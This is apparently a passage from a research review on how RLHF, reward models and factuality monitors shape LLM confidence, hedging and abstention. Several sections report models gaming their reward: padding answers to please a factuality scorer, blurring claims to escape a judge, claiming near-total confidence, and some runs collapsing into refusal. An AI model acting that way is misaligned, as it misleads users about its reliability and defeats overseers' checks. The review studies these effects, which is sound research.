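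OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model's matched less well. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report as evidence that post-training hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) reports that its temperature correction is most useful for models that have been through RLHF.

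More recent open models show the effect too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six of them on MMLU before and after post-training, measuring each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to the option letters.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
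| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

The average error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and it rose less for the larger model in each family. Most of the increase came from the training itself. The chat format, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant, added only about 0.03.

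Post-training involves more than RLHF, however. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Nakkiran and colleagues could separate the stages for one family of models built on Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. This suggests that training on preferences worsened the calibration.

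Two other papers point to supervised fine-tuning. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning made several models overconfident on MMLU without any RLHF. Label smoothing, which trains a model toward slightly less than full certainty about each word, reduced the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models can produce answers with specified frequencies. In all three model families tested, the post-trained models missed the frequencies by more than their base models did. The gap was larger for Mistral 7B v0.3 (0.26), whose makers describe only supervised fine-tuning, than for Llama 3.1 8B (0.15), which went through RLHF. How much damage training does probably depends on the examples as well as the method, and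 preference training is only one cause.

Sharper probabilities also make honest hedging harder to measure. If training raises the probability a model assigns to 1741 from 0.6 to 0.92, the unhedged statement "He moved in 1741" matches the model's intrinsic confidence much more closely, although the model is no more likely to be right. Scores on a test of faithful calibration could therefore improve after RLHF while users get worse information.

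Rewording a question may reveal some of the hidden uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model.

### Do stated percentages avoid the damage?

Tian and colleagues tested whether a model trained with RLHF could still report its confidence accurately when asked. They compared models' stated percentages with how often the models repeated an answer in ten samples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 when confidence was estimated from the samples and 0.068 when it was taken from the stated percentages. For GPT-4, the errors were 0.078 and 0.024.

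The advantage of stated percentages over sampling was less consistent elsewhere. On the science questions in SciQ, ChatGPT's error fell only from 0.256 with sampling to 0.234 when it gave one answer with a percentage, but fell to 0.065 when it gave four candidate answers with a percentage for each. Claude 1's error was higher with single percentages (0.265) than with sampling (0.216). Hedging phrases could also beat sampling. ChatGPT's error was 0.166 when it chose from a fixed list of phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely", which the researchers converted to numbers using a survey.

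These results suggested that RLHF damaged the probabilities but left the model able to describe its uncertainty. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that newer open models described their uncertainty less accurately after post-training. Averaged over their six models, the error of stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61, and the error of verbal ratings, from "very low" to "very high", rose from 0.34 to 0.50. Both errors were far larger than those of the option probabilities.

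The two tests measure different things, so their results don't directly conflict. Tian and colleagues had each model rate its own best guesses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of four options, three of them wrong, as the model's own answer and had the model rate it. A model that always gave 100% confidence would have an error of 0.75 on this test, and the post-trained models were not far from that.

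Part of the overconfidence disappeared when the same option appeared in the user's message instead. The average stated percentage fell by 18 points, the average verbal rating fell by 27, and calibration improved. A company could likewise send a finished answer back to the model as if a user had suggested it. This would give the company a better estimate of whether the answer is right, but it wouldn't add a hedge to the answer.

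### Where the hedges go

The main evidence on wording comes from Zhou and colleagues, who looked for the training stage at which the 2023 models began to prefer strengtheners to hedges. They gave the same prompts to three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, though the chat models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

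Raising the temperature corrected Kadavath and colleagues' probabilities, but raising it to its maximum did not restore the preference for hedges. This is good evidence that the effects on probabilities and wording are separate.

Zhou and colleagues then examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

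Finally, they counted markers in four datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). So the raters mildly disliked hedges but did not favor strengtheners such as "I'm certain". That dislike of hedges may be enough to explain why the RLHF models used more strengtheners. The prompts mostly asked the models to express how certain they were, so plain statements fit poorly, and the reward model penalized hedges more than strengtheners.

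Besides human preferences, training text may also influence how models hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted epistemic markers in training text and found that their frequency varies by subject. The paper suggests that a model's expressions of doubt will partly reflect those in its training text.

### From a small dislike to a large penalty

The raters' bias was far smaller than the reward model's. Reward models usually learn from pairs by assuming that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B is

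$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The counts imply that raters chose a text containing a hedge about 47% of the time (4.47/(4.47 + 5.02) = 0.47). A reward difference of about 0.12 would reproduce that rate. The reward model's actual difference between plain and hedged openings was 5.88, about 50 times as large. That would correspond to raters choosing the plain opening 99.7% of the time.

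The form of the test probably explains much of this. The reward model had learned from complete texts, but Zhou and colleagues tested it on openings with no answer, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". That looks like a failure to answer, and nothing else in the text could offset the hedge. Hedged texts in the training data may also have been worse in other ways, in which case the reward model could have learned to treat the hedge as a sign of a bad answer.

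Reward models exaggerate other human preferences too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), four reward models chose answers with certain surface traits, including jargon and vagueness, much more often than people did. Reward models can favor vagueness and still penalize hedging, because vague answers can sound completely sure. For example, "Euler moved to Berlin in the eighteenth century" is vague about the date but contains no hedge.

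Training can also turn a small reward difference into a large change in behavior. Suppose a reward model copied the raters' bias exactly, with a difference of 0.116, and training used a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.05. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one would grow by a factor of about $e^{0.116/0.05} \approx 10$. A model that had hedged half of its answers would then hedge about 9% of them. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but the calculation shows that raters don't have to dislike hedging strongly for training to greatly reduce it.

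### Current reward models penalize hedges more

The OpenAssistant reward model is small and old, so its scores alone are weak evidence of how developers train models now. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside four newer reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They used complete answers, worded either "The answer is X" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model lost across four sets of questions when only the correct answer was hedged. The other columns give results for MMLU alone.

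| Reward model | Accuracy lost (points) | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | 46% | 38% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 31% | 3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 56% | 6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 57% | 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% | 2% |

The newer reward models lost two to three times as much accuracy as the old one. The old one wasn't necessarily fairer, because it was close to guessing on some of the tasks even without hedges and so had little accuracy to lose. But the comparison shows that the bias wasn't limited to one weak model. On MMLU, the leaderboard's top model scored an unhedged wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one on more than half of the questions.

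The last column matters most for incentives. These reward models usually penalized a hedged error more than a plain one, so a model trained on their scores would gain by dropping the hedge whether its answer was right or wrong. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, where it gave the hedged error the higher score 63% of the time.

The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions it ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it ranked wrongly. Fein and colleagues tested only one fairly strong hedge, so "probably" might be penalized less. Still, their results are consistent with the LLM judges' bias against hedged answers, and a developer who combined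 such a judge with such a reward model would penalize the same hedge twice.

### Rewards for high stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to confidence stated as a number. They took answers that people had ranked and added a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When the answers were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even for answers that people had rejected.

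They then tried two changes to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each answer appears with both a high and a low confidence score, and the reward model learns to score high confidence above low for the answer that people chose, and low above high for the one they rejected. The loss for each pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(R(\text{chosen, high}) - R(\text{chosen, low})\bigr) - \ln \sigma\bigl(R(\text{rejected, low}) - R(\text{rejected, high})\bigr),$$

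where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that converts reward differences to probabilities. PPO-M needs no new labels, because it treats people's choices as a stand-in for correctness.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, gets a reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to between 0 and 1, the final reward is

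$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

If the average reward is 1, an answer with a reward of 2 gets 2.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 when it states 10%. An answer with a reward of 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

Neither formula is a proper scoring rule for confidence, though. In PPO-C the reward is linear in $s$, so the best policy is to state 100% when the answer will probably score above average and 0% otherwise, never an intermediate value such as 70%.

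The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The last column is the sum of the accuracy and the calibration error, which equals the model's average stated confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 93% |
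| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | nearly 100% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 82% |

The middle row shows the most direct test of whether a biased reward teaches overconfidence. The reward model was unaltered, but a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so the reward model's bias could affect what it stated. The model apparently learned to claim almost full confidence whatever its answer, which left its AUROC near chance. Under ordinary PPO, no training prompts asked for confidence, and stated confidence barely changed.

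Both corrections reduced the calibration error without harming accuracy, and they largely preserved scores on general conversation benchmarks. They mostly lowered the models' confidence overall and did little to improve discrimination between right and wrong answers. Their AUROCs stayed between 0.49 and 0.61 across the six datasets in this setting.

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their results are more mixed. For Llama 3 8B, PPO lowered the calibration error in nine of twelve combinations of dataset and prompt. On grade-school math with step-by-step reasoning, the model's implied confidence rose from 98% to nearly 100%, but its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. For Mistral 7B, the calibration error of direct answers rose on five of six datasets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

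Some newer reward models seem to treat stated confidence more sensibly. Fein and colleagues attached the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model favored and whether it could identify the correct answer. The correlation was zero for OpenAssistant's model, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B also had one of the largest penalties for "I'm not entirely sure", so a reward model can handle confidence labels fairly well and still penalize hedges.

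### Removing the bias from a reward model

The bias against hedging is fairly easy to remove from a reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted the component along that direction from each answer's representation before the model scored it. The accuracy lost to hedging fell from an average of 22.6 points to nearly zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

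The edit also made the scores depend more on whether the reward model could rank the answers correctly. After the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a correct MMLU answer higher on 65% of the questions it ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly. The same method was less reliable for confidence labels. At full strength, it doubled Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation to 0.39 but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because it removed useful information along with the bias.

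Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the edited rewards. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did so in *BiasReducer*, using a similar edit that makes a reward model depend less on traits such as length, confidence and flattery. Their language models became less wordy and flattered users less, and maintained the quality of their answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues report no separate result for hedging, so it remains to be shown that an edited reward model would bring back honest hedges.

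## What happens to hedging when models are trained on correctness or factuality scores?

When developers rewarded models only for right answers, the models stated near-total confidence and almost stopped abstaining. When the reward came from a factuality scorer, models mostly changed what they claimed, by leaving out risky details or adding safe ones. These experiments measured stated confidence percentages, abstentions, length and errors, but their main results don't include how often a model wrote "I think" or "probably" before and after training. We can therefore only infer the effect on hedging words.

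### Rewarding only right answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, on the same questions with two different rewards. The questions came from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The first reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the second, the model also stated a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and lost points according to the Brier score:

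$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-c)^2 & \text{if right} \\ -c^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the average reward is $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. The model therefore does best to give its likeliest answer and state its true confidence. Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that was 50% sure and said so would average about −0.19, while a deliberately absurd answer at 0% confidence would score 0.

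| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right/wrong reward scored as a model would if it stated 100% confidence every time. On HotpotQA it got 37% of the answers wrong, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50, the same as chance. The base model was already badly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of up to 93%, and training removed what little variation there was in its stated confidence.

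Calibration on HotpotQA still improved, because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, which brought it closer to the model's inflated confidence. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. Damani and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on mathematics problems. Calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere. They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their results support this only for subjects the model wasn't trained on.

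The model with the right/wrong reward never had to state its confidence during training. Damani and colleagues asked for it only in the tests, so the shift toward 100% confidence was a side effect. Prompting this model to reason about its uncertainty first reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without such reasoning, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt. They left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that penalty might have limited the change.

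In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in two released reasoning models, whose long answers were less factual than those of similar models that don't write out long reasoning. A web search supported 55.0% of the claims in DeepSeek-V3's answers but only 44.7% of those in the answers of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model. The figures were 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 38.3% for its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning aimed mainly at mathematics and code caused the drop. That is plausible, but the models in each pair differ in more than the reward, and the comparison didn't measure how confident the false claims sounded.

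### When "I don't know" earns no more than an error

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small chat models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, to test how different rewards affect abstention. The right/wrong reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The table shows the results when the models answered from memory.

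| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right/wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, right/wrong reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

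Abstention vanished under the right/wrong reward. Llama's abstentions fell by 15.4 percentage points, while its correct answers rose by 2.7 points and its errors by 12.7. A user of the trained model would get slightly more correct answers but lose nearly every warning that the model didn't know.

The training algorithm explains why abstention disappeared so completely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Damani and colleagues also used, samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under the right/wrong reward, errors and abstentions both score −1, so a group with no correct answers changes nothing. If the group contains even one correct answer, any abstentions score below average and become less likely. Training can therefore reduce abstention but never increase it.

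Under the three-way reward, an abstention scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. With two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −3/8, so the abstention's score of 0 is above average. This amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

After training with the three-way reward, Llama's errors fell by 28 points and its correct answers by only 1.4. Qwen's errors fell by 39 points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, almost a fifth of those it had given before. When the models could read retrieved documents, both gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than before training.

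Neither reward has a separate category for hedged answers such as "I think it was 1741". If the grader counts this as a plain answer, the hedge doesn't change the reward. If the grader counts it as an abstention, hedging a correct answer lowers the reward by one point under the three-way reward and by two under the right/wrong reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues also found that the three-way reward raised the model's confidence in its outputs. A model trained this way could end up either answering firmly or declining, and rarely hedging, but they did not measure hedged answers.

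### Penalizing and rewarding abstention

A variation on this experiment comes closest to testing what happens when honest admissions of doubt are penalized. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama with retrieved documents and changed only the reward for abstaining. The second column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
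|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Penalizing abstention by half a point reduced it by 8.6 percentage points compared with the neutral reward. Errors rose by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1. Rewarding abstention reduced errors by 3.6 points, but it also reduced correct answers by 6.1. These are small differences between single training runs, but they are in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

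Other attempts show that the reward alone doesn't determine how often a model refuses to answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce five published methods for making models more factual. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 67% confident. With an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning, the refusal rate was 0.2% in the last fifth of training. Without that stage, or with the learning rate in the released code, the model collapsed into refusing.

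The released KnowRL model also declines most SimpleQA questions. Its score still rises because refusals are excluded, so a team that looked only at this score would see an improvement and miss the refusals.

Another of the five methods, FAITH, is designed to reward appropriate refusals, but it eliminated refusals when Amatya and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B. The model had declined 812 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions before the training and declined none afterward. Correct answers rose from 34 to 49, and wrong ones from 154 to 951. They attribute this to the earlier fine-tuning, which used short reference answers as targets, and to a reward model that accepted any answer found within the reference. The model learned to reply in one word, which left no room to express doubt.

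### Training against a factuality scorer

Rewards for long answers usually depend on claim-by-claim scorers such as VeriScore. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a reward with three parts:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims, $F$ is the number that the evidence supports, and $W$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and general quality count. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. "Win rate" is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's.

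| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Factual precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

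Unsupported claims fell by more than half in most versions, but the models trained without the quality term also became less useful. They padded their answers with true, general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and said that details of his work were "not readily available". It then listed facts about immigration law, and the scorer rewarded it for this padding.

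Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for factuality alone makes answers shorter, since a single safe claim has perfect precision. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the same reason for adding detail and quality terms. In the table, however, the precision-only reward produced more supported claims than the original model. This may be because the "+1" in the formula gives longer accurate answers higher scores. One true claim scores 1/2, while nine score 9/10.

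Chen and colleagues did not measure hedging. Whether training encourages it depends on how the scorer handles hedged claims. Suppose an answer has nine supported claims and the model is unsure about a tenth. Stated without a hedge, the tenth claim makes the precision term 10/11 if it is supported and 9/11 if it isn't. If the scorer leaves hedged claims out, hedging the tenth gives 9/10 either way, which is a higher score on average when the model is less than 90% sure of the claim. If the scorer removes the hedge and checks the claim, hedging doesn't change the score. If it counts hedged claims as unsupported, hedging lowers the score whenever the claim is supported.

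The size of the gains is also in dispute. When Amatya and colleagues tested the five methods on the same base model, almost none of them improved on it significantly. Their run of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original amount of training, so its results are better evidence about short training than about the method. In that run, the share of supported claims in biographies didn't rise, and abstention fell from 81% to 41% on SimpleQA but rose from 11% to 37% on TruthfulQA. Irrelevant true claims appeared in 36% of the biographies, but they were at least as common with the other methods that produced long answers. The reward rose with the number of such claims, so there was an incentive to pad, whether or not training caused the padding.

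VeriScore made errors that could affect what models learn. Two people checked 300 claims, and where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward built on it would penalize many well-supported claims, and could push models toward well-documented facts even when they could correctly state more obscure ones. Hedging such a claim wouldn't prevent the penalty unless the scorer took hedges into account.

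Training can also use a detector to reward models for admitting mistakes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes of internal activity to find likely hallucinations in answers from Gemma 3 12B. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Other probes rewarded retractions and corrections that fixed the problem. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%.

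Of the 58%, 10 percentage points came from the model itself hallucinating less, 35 from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from the errors that these interventions fixed directly. So most of the benefit disappears without the monitor. Prasad and colleagues trained the model to take back doubtful claims when prompted, which is an expression of uncertainty, but they don't report whether it hedged more in its first attempt.

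Training can make models say less in image captioning too. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to describe images, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the judge. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. The average score on a separate captioning benchmark fell from 69.5 to 65.8 when the judge had no reference caption.

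The main method in *ClaimDiff-RL* instead has the judge list and check each difference between the model's caption and a reference. Even then, the weight on serious errors controlled how much the model left out. With equal weights, the captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts, compared with 1.32 and 0.92 when serious errors were weighted more heavily. The model could satisfy a stricter penalty by omitting details rather than by sounding surer of them.

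### Selecting answers and filtering training data

A monitor's score can also influence a model when it is used to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest factual precision and fine-tuned the model on the answers they kept. The share of supported claims rose by 10.9 percentage points, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision seems to have favored answers with fewer claims.

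They then used DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, keeping only pairs of similar length so that the model couldn't just learn to write shorter answers. This restored the detail and raised the share of supported claims to 67.8%, but the win rate dropped to 37.8%.

When candidate answers are otherwise equal, selecting the highest-scoring one can remove most hedges from the fine-tuning data, even if nobody filters for style. Suppose a model hedges 80% of its answers to a question, all with the same content, and the scorer rates unhedged answers slightly higher. If the best of ten samples is kept, it will be hedged only when all ten are, which happens $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of the time. In practice, the effect would be smaller because differences in accuracy would often change the score more than hedging does.

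Developers can also use filtering to teach models to express uncertainty. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which finds questions the model never gets right in 256 attempts and changes their target answers to "I don't know". R-Tuning raised Qwen's abstention rate on CRAG without retrieved documents from 21% to 64% and halved its correct answers.

Llama trained with R-Tuning also abstained on questions the original model could answer. On grade-school arithmetic, it abstained 91% of the time, although the original model had got 83% of the problems right. This may be partly because fine-tuning taught Llama to skip its reasoning, since fine-tuning on ordinary answers also cut its accuracy, to 16%. With the three-way reward, the model abstained on 3% of the same problems and got 85% right. Reinforcement learning adjusts to what the model can do as it trains, whereas R-Tuning fixes its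 labels in advance.

Supervised examples may matter more than their usual preliminary role suggests. When Amatya and colleagues compared each of the five methods with its supervised stage alone, the later training changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 percentage points. They think the examples had already set the format and length of the answers. If so, a developer who removed hedges from those examples could determine how sure the model sounds before training with a monitor's reward began. None of these experiments tested that directly.

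### Blurring claims to escape a penalty

If a monitor penalizes false claims, a model can avoid the penalty by making claims that are harder to call false. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes this as a common problem in captioning. A model that might be wrong about an object can express doubt ("possibly a bicycle", "might be a bicycle") or name two possibilities ("a bicycle or a scooter"). Any of these wordings can keep the claim from being marked as an error if the judge is lenient with vague claims.

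Here the pressure to avoid errors produces more hedging than the evidence warrants, which is the opposite of the worry that monitors teach false confidence. Readers are still worse off, because when every claim is hedged, they can't tell from the hedges which claims to doubt.

Models can also learn to cover several possibilities without expressing any doubt. *CoRe* (2026) trained a model to rewrite users' queries for a video search engine. An early version learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The system that scored relevance slightly favored queries whose words overlapped with more videos, so the longer queries scored higher. The developers then added a length penalty. The paper calls this "hedging" in the sense of spreading bets, which is unrelated to the model's confidence in a fact. But the same mechanism would work for factual questions if a grader accepted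 "1740 or 1741" as correct.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) avoid using reinforcement learning to teach hedging phrases. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, they train models to state numerical confidence, then add hedging phrases in a separate rewriting step. One of their reasons is that reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's range of outputs, and the usual measures of faithful hedging don't penalize repetition, so a model could score well while using the same hedge throughout.

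### Has anyone trained a model on an explicit hedge penalty?

No study found so far has trained a model on an explicit penalty for hedging and measured its calibration before and after. *ClaimDiff-RL* comes closest, because it does penalize hedges. The judge counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim, and the reward $R$ then shrinks further if the caption contains too many ambiguous phrases:

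$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\bigl(-k \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\bigr)$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", $n_{\text{free}}$ is a free allowance that depends on the caption's length, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $k$ were 0.1, a caption with three phrases over the allowance would keep 74% of its reward. Because of the allowance, an occasional "possibly" does not reduce the reward, as it would under a flat penalty on every hedge.

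The main evaluations cover hallucinations, missing facts, captioning ability and questions about images. They don't compare how sure the captions sound with how often they are right, so they can't show whether the penalty removed only empty hedges or honest ones too. The judge could also penalize honest hedges because it checks whether the image supports a definite claim, not whether the captioning model can see it. A model that can't quite read a street sign is right to write "possibly Oak Street", even if a better model could read the sign.

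The case that a hedge penalty would teach false confidence combines results from different experiments. Damani and colleagues show that a model's stated confidence can reach 100% when the reward ignores it. Wei, Yang and colleagues show that penalizing abstention makes models abstain less, and that most of the lost abstentions become wrong answers. The evidence that training changes hedging words comes from RLHF studies, where other differences between the models could explain part of the change.

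A consistent penalty on hedging would very likely make hedges rarer, since reinforcement learning suppresses whatever lowers the reward. What would replace them is much less certain. If the model had to answer and could not abstain, it would most likely make plain statements instead, and users would see more errors stated without a hedge. If it could abstain or leave out details without penalty, the captioning results and the collapsed KnowRL runs suggest that it might say less.

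## Do users and product decisions favor confident prose?

A model could still sound too sure after a company switches off its hallucination monitor, if users prefer confident answers and the product team provides them. In experiments, people treat answers without hedges as confident, and they are less keen to use a system whose answers begin with "I'm not sure". But they accept uncertainty in other forms, and hedges can help them avoid mistakes.

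### People read plain statements as confident

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game to test how wording affects reliance. Players saw a question about an obscure capital city and the opening of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's", but not the answer itself. Based on that wording alone, they chose to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later.

The 25 players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening contained a strengthener, and also when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When it contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. This fits van Elswyk's view that a plain statement signals knowledge by default. If training removes "I think" from an answer, people who would have checked it may accept it instead. The game probably exaggerates how much people check, though, because choosing to look something up took no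 effort.

New players then took part in 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. In one version, Marvin used strengtheners only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. In two other versions, five of the first 20 answers broke this pattern:

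- When Marvin stated five wrong answers with strengtheners, players made the right choice 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and 86% in the calibrated ones.
- When Marvin hedged five right answers, players scored lower at first (66%) but recovered to 98%.

Zhou and colleagues call the players in the overconfident version overreliant because they accepted 81% of the strengthened answers in the first 20 rounds, though only 66% were right. But under the game's scoring, accepting all of them was the best policy. Accepting an answer with a 66% chance of being right earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up earns nothing.

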